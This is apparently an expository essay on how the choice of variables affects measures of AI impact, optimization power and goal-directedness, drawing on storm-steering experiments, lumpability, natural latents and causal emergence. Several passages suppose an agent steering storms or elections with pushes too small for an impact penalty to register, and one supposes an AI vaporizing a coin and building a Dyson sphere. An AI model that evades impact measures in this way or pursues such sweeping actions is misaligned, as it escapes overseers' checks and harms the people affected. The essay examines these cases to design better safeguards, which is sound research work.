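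The pushes warmed the air at the chosen sites by 6.7 to 10.4°C and added a few grams of water vapour per kilogram of air. They were tiny compared with a weather system, though far larger than anything a butterfly or a transistor could produce. *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on Sandy and says that pushes of the required size are beyond current engineering. Pushes at sites chosen by how fast nearby air currents separate moved the track by 323 kilometres, about three times the average of 98 kilometres for pushes of equal energy at random sites.

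The toy models are weak evidence for the real atmosphere. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) uses one of them and says that the model cannot capture the complexity of atmospheric circulation. From the 1960s to the early 1980s, the United States tried to weaken hurricanes by cloud seeding in Project Stormfury, but did not establish that the seeding worked.

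The atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel told Gizmodo, in *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, that the main difficulty is that a weaker push has to come earlier to have time to grow, and the earlier it comes, the less predictable its result. He also pointed out that Sandy's altered track would have taken it dangerously close to Nantucket.

While both are small, the effect of the agent's push and the agent's error about the state of the air grow at the same rate. Waiting therefore makes the effect larger, but an effect that starts out smaller than the error stays smaller. The agent can choose the outcome only if its push starts out larger than the error.

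Many simulations avoid this problem by giving the controller perfect knowledge. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) criticize such experiments in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* for assuming that the weather is predictable without limit. In their own simulation, the controller had to estimate a cyclone's state from noisy observations, and it chose a new push every hour using a one-hour forecast. Over three days, it weakened the cyclone in five of six versions of the experiment, failing only in the one where it could act on the fewest places.

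Frequent correction thus made up for imperfect knowledge, as it does in Ott and colleagues' method. But the conditions favoured the controller, which used the same weather model that generated the cyclone and had dense observations of wind, humidity and temperature. Its pushes were also large, removing water vapour equivalent to about 25–50% of the evaporation from the sea surface where they acted. *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control for spatially localized suppression* (Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) concludes that influencing extreme weather remains far from operational practice.

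An agent that steered storms with pushes of this size would need aircraft or other heavy equipment, and it would measurably warm or dry the air at sites designers could add to the list of variables. The penalty could then register the push days before the storm changed course. Steering a storm with a push too small to register would require far better knowledge of the atmosphere than anyone has. The weather experiments don't show how small a push could steer an election or a stock market, where an agent might learn much more about the people involved than instruments can measure about the air.

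## Coarse-graining in measures of optimization

Unlike a careless agent, one that steers lightning onto a power station hits a one-in-a-million target every time. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the size of the target into a number. The calculation requires the agent's ranking of outcomes and a way to measure how large a group of outcomes is.

### Counting the outcomes that are at least as good

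To score an outcome x, one counts all the outcomes that rank at least as high, divides by the number of possible outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2:

OP(x) = −log₂(outcomes ranked at least as high as x / all outcomes)

The result is in bits, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. The lightning strike scores about 20 bits.

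Suppose someone wants as many heads as possible from 100 coins on a tray and ends up with 90. If each sequence of heads and tails is a separate outcome, about 1.9 × 10¹³ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible outcomes have at least 90 heads, so the score is about 55.9 bits. But one could equally well say that the outcome is the number of heads. The coins and the ranking are the same, but now 11 of the 101 possible outcomes are 90 or more, so the score is about 3.2 bits.

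| How the outcomes count | Share with at least 90 heads | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence equally | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 55.9 bits |
| Every total from 0 to 100 equally | 11/101 | 3.2 bits |
| "At least 90" and "fewer than 90" equally | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| By probability, for coins that land heads 90% of the time | 0.58 | 0.8 bits |

When every cell counts equally, splitting the cells with fewer than 90 heads raises the score, and splitting the others lowers it. By contrast, splitting cells never lowers total variation distance.

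For continuous outcomes, Yudkowsky replaces the count with a measure over the space, but the space doesn't determine which measure to use. Suppose a machine cuts cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and bigger is better. A cube with a side of 0.9 metres scores 3.3 bits if the measure is uniform over side length, and 1.9 bits if it is uniform over volume.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, use a default probability distribution p instead, which describes what one would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action:

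OP(x) = −log₂ p(an outcome at least as good as x)

This removes the dependence on cell size. Merging two sequences adds their probabilities, so the 90 heads score 55.9 bits whether one lists sequences or totals, if fair tosses are the default. Merging can change the score only when a cell mixes outcomes at least as good as x with worse ones.

Choosing the cells then amounts to choosing a default distribution, which a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called "the entire problem". The default has to reflect that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert. But working out how likely a taco is in each place is nearly the same task as working out how hard it is to get one. The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, yet the formula gives pressing the first a vastly higher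 score.

### What a ranking merges

Using exact states ruined the impact measure, but it does much less damage to measures of optimization. Any two sequences with 90 heads tie, so swapping one for the other doesn't change the score. A ranking is already a coarse-graining, with one cell for each group of outcomes that tie. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* makes this explicit by assigning configurations to macrostates, and the only property of a configuration that matters is how well it does on the objective.

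Yudkowsky argues that optimization would be impossible without this merging. Suppose a single switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows its position. An agent that forces it into the safe position turns two possible states into one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the uncertainty can't vanish, so it must move elsewhere, for instance into a photon of waste heat. The agent gains only because it cares about the switch and not the photon. If it cared about every physical detail equally, each improvement would come with an equal loss.

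A reader of the post asked whether some other mind might see only the photon and conclude that a photon maximizer had hit the switch by accident. That mind would rank the two positions of the switch equally. Measuring optimization power therefore doesn't require a separate list of macro-variables, but only because the agent's preferences already determine which differences between outcomes count.

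The ranking also limits what accidents can score. Suppose a gust of wind tosses the 100 coins again. It almost certainly changes the exact sequence, but it is no likelier than any other toss to produce many heads. In general, if a disturbance leaves the default probabilities unchanged,

P(the outcome scores at least b bits) ≤ 2⁻ᵇ

since a score of b bits requires an outcome from the top of the ranking, where the default puts a total probability of at most 2⁻ᵇ. An accident therefore averages no more than about 1.44 bits, however finely one describes the world.

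A single accident can still score well. If a sneeze diverts a hurricane from Florida, the outcome may rank far above what anyone expected. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel deal with this by scoring an action by the average over its possible outcomes. If a player picks a birthday as the number for a one-in-ten-million jackpot and wins, the outcome is worth 23 bits compared with choosing at random, but the decision to pick the birthday is worth about two millionths of a bit.

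Merging outcomes by rank makes optimization power a poor substitute for an impact measure. One of Yudkowsky's commenters imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that collects a star's entire output, to power a search of the universe for evidence that the coin survived. It scores at most 1 bit, because outcomes that differ only in things other than the coin are tied in its ranking.

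### Choosing the target after the event

The bound on accidents assumes that the ranking doesn't depend on the result. Suppose that after the gust scatters the coins, someone declares the sequence on the tray the best possible one. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences is that good, so the gust scores 100 bits, while the person who deliberately arranged 90 heads scored only 55.9. Any exact microstate is extremely improbable, so if the target is chosen afterwards, every accident looks like strong optimization, and a finer description raises its score.

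Yudkowsky raises the problem using the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string. He asks how one would know that no mind wanted exactly that string.

The simplest repair is to write the ranking down before looking. The bound then holds, and the gust has a chance of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of hitting the chosen sequence. Writing down several rankings and reporting the best score weakens the bound in proportion. With m rankings,

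P(some ranking gives at least b bits) ≤ m · 2⁻ᵇ

Allowing a thousand rankings reduces a score's credibility by about 10 bits, and allowing a separate ranking for each of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences reduces it by 100 bits, which is the most the gust could score.

This suggests a repair for cases where nobody wrote anything down: subtract the length of the target's description. Let L be the number of bits needed to state a ranking, in a code where no description is the beginning of another. In any such code, the quantities 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1 over all descriptions. So if net score means OP − L,

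P(some ranking gives a net score of at least b) ≤ Σ 2^(−L−b) ≤ 2⁻ᵇ

The ranking can now be chosen after seeing the coins, because the subtraction offsets the advantage of choosing it then. A typical sequence of 100 tosses has no description much shorter than 100 bits, so the subtraction cancels the gust's score. If "more heads is better" takes 25 bits to state, the outcome with 90 heads still scores about 31 bits.

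Yudkowsky's own answer is close to this. A message stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is should let the recipient shorten the description of what happens next by more than the length of the message. Otherwise, supposing that a mind is at work doesn't help with prediction. The supposition also has to improve on other short descriptions. If a coin always lands heads, saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing to saying that it always does. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* applies a similar comparison to behaviour. A goal that rewards exactly what an agent did can always explain its behaviour, but takes about as long to state as the behaviour itself. The interesting agents are those whose complicated behaviour follows from a much simpler goal.

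Fixing the ranking in advance and subtracting description length sometimes give different results. Suppose someone lays out the coins to match a random 100-bit password. A witness who has a copy of the password from the day before can fix the ranking in advance and measure 100 bits. A witness who has no copy and subtracts description length measures about zero. The layout was deliberate either way, so subtracting description length protects against false positives but misses agents with complicated goals. Human values might well be goals of this kind.

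Description length also depends on the language. The lengths in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but for 100 coins this constant could exceed the whole score. Someone who has seen the coins could pick a language with a one-word name for their sequence, so the language has to be fixed in advance, even if the target doesn't. A language with shorter words for temperatures than for molecular arrangements brings back a preference for certain variables, though a weaker one than a fixed list of variables would.

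Even a high score against a ranking fixed in advance isn't always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the formula to a p-value, which measures only how surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer was present, even though chance would produce a result that good less than once in a thousand tries. To infer an optimizer, we also need to know how likely the result would be if an optimizer were present.

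### Systems that return to their target

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by its robustness rather than by improbability. Such a system tends to move from any configuration in a wide *basin of attraction* into a much smaller *target configuration set*, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, a program that computes the square root of 2 by repeated correction converges on the same answer even if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Similarly, a building crew will replace a wall that somebody removes overnight.

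This gives a third way to detect a target chosen afterwards. If another gust disturbs the coins, they land in a different sequence and show no tendency to return to the first. This method requires being able to disturb the system or watch it start from different states, but it doesn't require recording a target beforehand or measuring a description.

Flint's definition also handles Filan's objection that a bottle cap would count as an optimizer because the cap keeps water in a small part of the available space. The objection is serious for measures that count microstates. If each water molecule is treated as equally likely to be inside or outside the bottle, a cap on a litre of water scores about 3 × 10²⁵ bits. Flint replies that the water has to start inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and that a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

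Deciding which configurations belong to the target also involves a choice of variables. Flint counts a growing tree as an optimizing system. Its target set contains every configuration with a fully grown tree, whatever the shape of its branches, so a tree that loses a branch still reaches the target set, but in a different configuration. Balls bouncing around a billiard table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them changes where they all stop.

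The balls do always stop, however, so if the target set contained every configuration with all the balls at rest, the table would reach it from nearly any start and after nearly any nudge. The balls' final positions are as sensitive to a disturbance as the positions of a tree's branches. Flint counts different branch positions as the same outcome but different ball positions as different outcomes. The definition doesn't require this difference, but it matches what people usually care about in trees and in billiards.

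The target also has to be small compared with the basin, and whether it is depends on what we count. Flint considers the universe, which tends towards maximum disorder, at most an extremely weak optimizing system, because nearly all its possible configurations are already close to maximum disorder. Similarly, shaking a tray of 100 coins that all start as heads will usually leave between 40 and 60 heads. About 96% of all sequences of heads and tails have a total in that range, so the target is hardly smaller than the basin. But the range includes only 21 of the 101 possible totals, so the target would seem fairly small if we counted totals instead.

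Robustness thus rules out accidental targets, but it doesn't determine which details to merge or how to count. A system's dynamics might also help us choose variables, if some variables are predictable from each other while the rest behave like noise.

### An impossibility result and its conditions

Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of the outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted the sizes of the differences to matter too, so that the second-best of three outcomes would score higher if it were almost as good as the best. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* they try measuring utility upwards from the worst outcome and calculating the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as x.

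The result depends on outcomes that never happen. If three equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 50 and 100, the best one accounts for two thirds of the expected utility and scores 0.58 bits. Adding an outcome with a utility of minus a million and a probability of zero raises that score to 1.58 bits, because the other three utilities are almost equal when measured from the new minimum. By the post's own formula, such an addition moves the score towards Yudkowsky's, which is higher here, rather than making it arbitrarily low as the post claims. The objection still holds, since a measure shouldn't depend on which impossible outcomes someone lists.

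Their follow-up post, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), asks whether any formula could do better. It assumes a finite set of outcomes, a default distribution p, a distribution pₐ for each action a, and a utility function u. The score should satisfy six formal requirements:

- It changes continuously with p, pₐ and u.
- It stays the same if all utilities are multiplied by a positive number.
- It stays the same if a constant is added to all utilities.
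- It is zero if the action leaves expected utility at its default level.
- It is higher for an action with higher expected utility.
- It is an average, under pₐ, of scores for the individual outcomes.

The post proves that a score meets all six exactly when it is the expected value of a rescaled version of u, shifted so that the default scores zero. One example is

OP(a) = (E_a[u] − E_p[u]) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

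where x₁ and x₂ are two outcomes chosen as a yardstick. This is just the gain in expected utility in different units. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel have a seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird", by which they mean partly that it shouldn't simply repeat expected utility. They conclude that no measure meets all seven.

The seventh requirement is informal, so this isn't a theorem, unlike the result about the other six. The post acknowledges that some subtler rescaling might be interesting, and calls the result moderately strong evidence. The result also doesn't count against measures that give up one of the six. Yudkowsky's measure gives up three: it jumps when two outcomes become tied, it can rank an action above one with higher expected utility, and it gives a positive score to actions that change nothing, such as the gust, whose score averages up to 1.44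 bits.

One might also doubt the requirements. A commenter on *Optimisation Measures* compared taking a menial job with robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. If the job pays slightly more, the requirements make it score higher, even though the robbery is harder to pull off. The reply was that difficulty is reasonable to measure, but that one may want to credit only useful optimization.

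Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which the post presents, gives up averaging over outcomes. It starts with a measure of disturbance that ignores goals, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and asks for the smallest disturbance that would have done at least as well:

OP(a) = min D(p‖p′), over all distributions p′ with E_p′[u] ≥ E_a[u]

This is an impact measure with a ranking built in. The formula never uses the divergence between the default and what the agent actually did, which may be infinite on exact states, as it was for Armstrong and Levinstein. The least disturbing p′ moves probability only between levels of utility. It leaves the proportions within each level unchanged, because changing them would add disturbance without adding utility. Rearranging molecules without affecting utility therefore scores zero, and no one has to list macro-variables.

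The measure gives odd results at the top of its scale. Raising the chance of heads on one fair coin from 50% to 99% scores about 2.3 bits, but guaranteeing heads scores infinity, because p′ then gives tails zero probability and the default does not. By Yudkowsky's formula, a coin that lands heads scores 1 bit in either case. The post allows infinite values, but the measure is somewhat less appealing because it gives a guaranteed head and a guaranteed utopia the same infinite score.

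### Goal-directedness depends on the variables too

The same choice arises in describing actions in later work, which measures how far a system's behaviour looks like the pursuit of a goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that treating a system as having goals makes sense if it helps to predict its behaviour. They assume a utility function and, for each level of success at it, use the most random behaviour compatible with that level as a model of the system. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's decisions than a uniform guess does.

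In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model's predictions beat the uniform guess by about 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect the utility in question.

The uniform guess gives every option on the list the same probability, so the score depends on which options are listed. This is the same problem as in the coin example, but with actions instead of outcomes. Suppose the cheese is always on the right and the mouse always turns right. If the options are "left" and "right", the mouse scores 1 bit. If the observer divides "left" into walking, running and hopping, there are four options and the mouse scores 2 bits. If the observer divides "right" instead, and the mouse uses the three gaits equally often, it scores 0.42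 bits.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, turn this kind of dependence into a general claim. They argue that any measurement of agency requires a reference frame with four parts:

- a boundary between the system and its environment
- a reference such as a set of causal variables, to decide whether the system is the source of its actions
- a principle that separates meaningful goals from trivial ones
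- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adapting

For the causal variables, they rely on Kenton and colleagues, who looked for agents in causal models and noted that the result depends on the variables in the model. One plausible set of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. For goals, they point out that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees can seem to want the room at 20 degrees, and that a rock can seem to want to roll downhill, both of which are goals chosen after the event.

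Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and say that a formal definition and proof remain to be done. They also call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, which their examples don't establish. A measurement can require a choice without every choice being equally good, and they suggest that one could select frames by their predictive or explanatory power. Yudkowsky's test of whether talk of a mind shortens the message is one such criterion. It rules out saying that a rock wants to roll downhill, since gravity is a shorter explanation. It is much less clear that the test would single out one set of variables for a complicated system.

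Fixing the variables in advance may not work for every system either. *A Matter of Time* (Amahury J., 2026) proposes a theory of biological agency in which each attribution must state its scale. One of the theory's four conditions, open-endedness, requires that a system reconstruct the variables and norms that define its own future viability. An observer who chose a ranking before such a change could keep measuring success at something the system no longer pursues.

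## Letting the dynamics choose the variables

Some quantities obey laws of their own. An engineer can predict how fast a cup of tea cools from its temperature, the temperature of the room and a few properties of the cup, without knowing where any molecule is. The average height of the people on a train obeys no such law, because it depends on who gets on next. If designers could identify quantities like temperature using physics alone, they could build an impact measure from them without deciding what matters.

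There are three proposals for choosing variables based on a system's dynamics. One uses large-scale variables whose current values predict their future values, another uses information that appears in many distant places, and the third uses the scale at which causes determine their effects most tightly.

### Variables that predict their own future

A *Markov chain* is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Sorting the states into cells usually spoils this, because the next cell may depend on which state within the present cell the system is in. In the 1960s John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition under which the property survives, now called *strong lumpability*. As *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates their theorem, all the states in a cell A must have the same total probability of moving to a cell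 B, for every choice of A and B:

P(B | x) = P(B | x′) for all x and x′ in A

Kemeny and Snell's example is the weather in the Land of Oz, where one can merge rain and snow into "bad weather" because a nice day is equally likely to follow either.

The following example passes with one partition and fails with another. Suppose a storm near an island is either weak or strong and lies off the north or south shore. From one day to the next, a weak storm has a 20% chance of becoming strong and is equally likely to end up off either shore. A strong storm has a 40% chance of weakening and a 90% chance of staying off the same shore. Changes in strength and location are independent of each other.

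| Today | Weak, north tomorrow | Weak, south tomorrow | Strong, north tomorrow | Strong, south tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, north | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Weak, south | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Strong, north | 36% | 4% | 54% | 6% |
| Strong, south | 4% | 36% | 6% | 54% |

Sorting by strength meets the condition. Each weak state has a 20% chance of moving to the strong cell, and each strong state has a 40% chance of moving to the weak cell. Someone who records only the storm's strength can therefore predict its future strength as well as someone who records everything.

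Sorting storms by shore does not meet this condition. A weak storm off the north shore has a 50% chance of still being there tomorrow, and a strong one has a 90% chance. So someone who records only the shore could predict tomorrow's shore better by also using the records from earlier days. In the long run, a storm that stayed put yesterday has a 66% chance of staying put today, against 59% for a storm that crossed over yesterday, because storms that stay put are more likely to be strong.

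If an agent strengthened a weak storm, an impact measure that used the strength cells would count it as impact. The total variation distance would be 1 on that day, 0.4 a day later and 0.16 the day after. Moving a storm from one shore to the other would score 0 on every day, even if only one shore has a city.

*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) states that the sorted process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution if and only if the partition is strongly lumpable. This makes the condition attractive for an impact measure, because an agent can't change the odds of any later cell by picking a particular state within the current one. The agent in the baker's map example could control the map through digits too small for the grid only because the grid fails this condition. But even with strong lumpability, an agent may still be able to affect things the cells don't record,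 such as the shore in the case of the strength cells.

The condition also doesn't determine which cells to use, because two trivial partitions always satisfy it. If all the states share one cell, every state has a 100% chance of moving to that cell. If every state has its own cell, no cell contains two states whose transition probabilities could differ. *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) excludes these cases by calling a chain lumpable only if some non-trivial partition works. These two partitions are the worst possible for an impact measure, because a single cell gives every plan a score of 0, and one cell per state makes the measure depend on exact states again.

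Excluding the two trivial partitions still leaves a choice. Four of the fifteen ways to partition the storm's states satisfy the condition. From finest to coarsest, they keep every state separate, merge only the two weak states, group the states by strength, and merge all the states. Each of these refines the next, but *The lumpability property for a family of Markov chains* (2013) notes that a chain can have several lumpings that don't refine one another. Finding the lumpings is also hard. A chain with 20 states has more than 50 trillion partitions, and *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) observes that the condition doesn't help search through so many.

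### Beginning with a question

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore choose variables in two stages. Observers start with the quantities they can measure and want to predict. If these don't predict their own future, the observers add variables until they do. For a particle moving at constant velocity, position alone doesn't predict the next position, but position and velocity together do. Shalizi and Moore show that any starting set of observables has a single coarsest refinement that predicts its own future, so once the observers have chosen the starting set, the physics determines the final variables.

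The result still depends heavily on the starting variable. Someone who starts with the storm's strength can stop at once, while someone who starts with the shore has to add the strength and ends up with all four states. The interval between observations matters too. Shalizi and Moore give the example of measuring the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. Each reading is useless for predicting the next, so the procedure merges everything into one cell.

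They also suggest a way to compare levels of description. The *predictive efficiency* of a variable is the share of its information that helps predict its own future. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature and pressure, specifying the internal energy takes 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help predict its future in steps of a millisecond, an efficiency of 87%. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only about half of them help predict its future, even in steps of a nanosecond.

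That counts against the finest partition in this example, but in general it favors whatever stays the same. A quantity that never changes has an efficiency of 100%, whether it is the number of atoms in a sealed box or the arrangement of scratches on a stone. A microscopic description that exactly determined its own next state would also reach 100%. Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions", and they don't claim to have removed the observer's choice.

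### The dispute over entropy

Physicists had already argued about which macro-variables to choose, because entropy depends on the choice. The entropy of a macrostate reflects how many microstates share the same values of those variables. E. T. Jaynes concluded that entropy is a property of a description of a system, and depends on which variables an experimenter controls.

Suppose a wall separates one mole of gas from another mole at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes the wall. If the gases are different, the entropy rises by about 11.5 joules per kelvin. If they are the same, it doesn't change. Suppose instead that they are two forms of argon that no existing instrument can tell apart. A chemist who treats them as one gas calculates no change in entropy, and no engine this chemist can build will extract work from the mixing. A later chemist, who has a membrane that lets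 only one form through, calculates a rise of 11.5 joules per kelvin and can extract work. On Jaynes's view, each calculation is correct for the variables that chemist controls.

Shalizi and Moore object that if entropy measured only an observer's lack of knowledge, an ice cube would melt when somebody became ignorant enough of it. The objection works against the idea that entropy is purely in the mind, but it is weaker against the example of the two chemists, because having the membrane is a physical fact and the second chemist's engine runs regardless of what anyone believes.

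Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, gives a fuller answer to the charge that coarse-graining is "anthropocentric". Robertson thinks the usual defence of coarse-graining, that instruments have limited precision and so cells should be as large as the smallest difference anyone can measure, both invites this charge and fails. Cells that match an instrument's precision may not have laws of their own. Physicists also don't use the resolution of any instrument when they derive large-scale equations, so better microscopes are unlikely to change those equations.

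Robertson instead justifies a coarse-graining by the *autonomy* of the resulting dynamics. The method splits the probability distribution over microstates into a relevant part, ρ_r, which the coarse-graining keeps, and an irrelevant part, ρ_ir, which it discards. The dynamics are autonomous if the relevant part alone determines how the relevant part changes:

dρ_r/dt = f(ρ_r)

In practice this requires assuming that the discarded part contains no information at the start, and that any later influence of discarded details fades quickly compared with the changes in ρ_r. Coarse-graining at every step then gives the same forecast as tracking every detail and coarse-graining only at the end.

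Many descriptions fail this test. Robertson's example is the centre of mass of the population of Cambridge, which is useless if the only way to predict its movement is to track every resident and recompute the average. On this account, physicists can't choose the size of the cells freely, because only certain coarse-grainings produce autonomous laws.

The best-known exception is the spin echo. In this experiment the spins of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field drift out of step, and a coarse-grained description treats their order as lost. A radio pulse then brings them back into step, and they emit a signal that comes from the correlations the description discarded. Some critics reject coarse-graining altogether for this reason. Robertson replies that the method doesn't apply where discarded correlations matter, and that such cases are fortunately rare. Te Vrugt (2021) argues that the success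 of these methods in predicting how systems approach equilibrium suggests there is something right about them, despite philosophers' objections.

That is a reasonable answer for a physicist studying gases, but it is less reassuring when an agent chooses the microstates. Correlations that later reappear at a large scale are rare in an undisturbed gas, but an agent that steers a storm with a carefully calculated push creates them deliberately. Strong lumpability would rule this out because it covers every starting distribution, whereas autonomy in Robertson's sense holds only for suitable ones.

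Robertson also grants that people's interests and abilities affect which levels of description they find useful. A creature small enough to handle single molecules might not see the second law of thermodynamics as an obvious regularity. In Robertson (2021), *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, autonomy comes in degrees. A graded condition fits real systems better than an all-or-nothing one, but designers would have to decide how much autonomy is enough.

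### Information that survives at a distance

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth starts from a different feature of large-scale variables. To predict the orbit of a planet, an astronomer needs the mass, position and velocity of its star, and can ignore the motion of the star's plasma. On Wentworth's account, an abstraction of a system keeps only the information that is relevant far away. If X is the full state of the system, a summary f(X) is good enough when

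P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for everything Y at a distance. Noise in between wipes out nearly all the rest of X.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn a related idea into a theorem. A *latent* is a variable that someone's model uses to explain observations, such as the bias of a die. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
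- Redundancy: one can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A standard example is two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and given the temperature, chaos makes the molecules of one chunk almost independent of those of the other. So the temperature is approximately a natural latent.

The same reasoning works across time. If the gas is in a sealed, insulated container, its energy stays constant while collisions scramble its molecules. An observer with imprecise instruments would find that the gas now and the gas an hour later share almost nothing except their energy. Wentworth and Lorell describe this pattern for Markov chains, where after enough steps one component of the state has almost certainly persisted and the rest has become random.

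In the gas, these conditions reject both trivial partitions that pass the lumpability test. A variable with only one value is redundant, because one can work it out from anything. But it doesn't mediate, because measuring the temperature of one chunk still improves the forecast for the other. The exact state of the first chunk mediates, but it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the second chunk.

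In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but may use different latents, each of which meets the mediation condition. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

In the exact case the argument is short:

1. If Alice's latent is natural, she can calculate it from X₁ or from X₂, and both calculations give the same answer.
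2. Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two answers are independent too.
3. A quantity that is independent of itself can have only one value. Bob's latent therefore fixes Alice's.
4. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, since both meet the mediation condition. Alice's guarantee covers these choices only if each of them determines her latent, which is the redundancy condition.

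So any two natural latents over the same X₁ and X₂ contain the same information. The result also tolerates small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, flipped 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

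Natural latents are attractive for impact measures because designers and an AI might still share some of these variables even if their concepts are quite different. A measure over natural latents would register an ice age, since any region of the atmosphere reveals it, but would not be affected by rearrangements of the air. It would also register an agent steering hurricanes onto cities, which a yearly hurricane count would miss. Satellite images, newspapers and insurance files all record where a hurricane came ashore, so the place of landfall is close to a natural latent over those records.

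But the same records show which of two empty shores a hurricane hit, and both birth registers and relatives' memories contain information about which child was born. Redundancy depends on how widely information has spread, and chaotic accidents also leave widespread traces. The agent would therefore still have to average over its uncertainty first to keep unforeseeable storms and births out of the score.

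A natural latent also need not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent given some value that each of them determines. The storm has no exact natural latent. Any of its four states can follow any other, so tomorrow's state never rules out any state for today, and only a constant can be determined from either day alone. At the storm's long-run frequencies, a constant leaves 0.29 bits of information shared between the two days unexplained. If today's full state is the latent, 1.63 bits of it cannot be recovered from tomorrow's state. Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate, and an approximate latent requires someone to decide how much error to allow.

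A more serious objection is that the theorem assumes Alice and Bob already agree on what X₁ and X₂ are. The bias of a die isn't redundant across individual rolls, because a single roll reveals little about it, but it is nearly redundant across two batches of 500 rolls. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations this way because it gives much better error bounds.

The gas in the sealed container shows how much depends on this choice. In a deterministic and reversible world, its exact state now determines its exact state in an hour, and vice versa. If X₁ and X₂ are those exact states, the whole microstate meets both conditions, but the energy doesn't, because it doesn't explain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. The energy becomes a natural latent only after someone blurs the observations, and that blurring is itself a coarse-graining.

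Wentworth and Lorell usually think of the parts as separated in space or time, though their mathematics doesn't require it. This convention is sensible but doesn't settle how large the parts should be or how precisely to observe them. They can reply that, in practice, many minds still seem to find the same variables in the same surroundings. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and engineers can merge neural networks, which suggests that different networks form similar internal representations. This is some evidence of convergence, but it doesn't show that the shared variables include everything worth protecting.

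### The scale with the strongest causes

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel compares scales by how tightly causes and effects fit together. His theory of *causal emergence*, which he introduced with colleagues in 2013, uses a quantity called *effective information*. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its states with equal probability and asks how much the next state reveals about the state it was set to:

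EI = H(next state) − average of H(next state | present state)

Here H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits. For a system with n states, Hoel splits the result into two parts:

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) · log₂ n

Determinism is high if each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high if many states lead to the same successors. Merging states can remove randomness and duplication, so a large-scale description can have more effective information than a detailed one. The original theory selected the scale with the most effective information.

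*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel 2025) revises this in two ways. The new score leaves out log₂ n, which favoured descriptions with many states, and uses only determinism minus degeneracy, which runs from 0 to 1. Hoel also follows a path of successively coarser descriptions and credits each one with what it adds, instead of choosing a single best scale. Each description on the path must be consistent with the microscopic dynamics, a requirement closely related to lumpability.

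The effect of the change is clearest in a system that has eight states in two groups of four and moves at random within its starting group, never leaving it. Merging each group into one state leaves the effective information at 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the original theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1.

The storm near the island gives these results for its three partitions with more than one cell that pass the lumpability test:

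| Cells | Effective information | Determinism minus degeneracy |
|---|---|---|
| All four states | 0.390 bits | 0.195 |
| Weak; strong and north; strong and south | 0.321 bits | 0.203 |
| Weak; strong | 0.125 bits | 0.125 |

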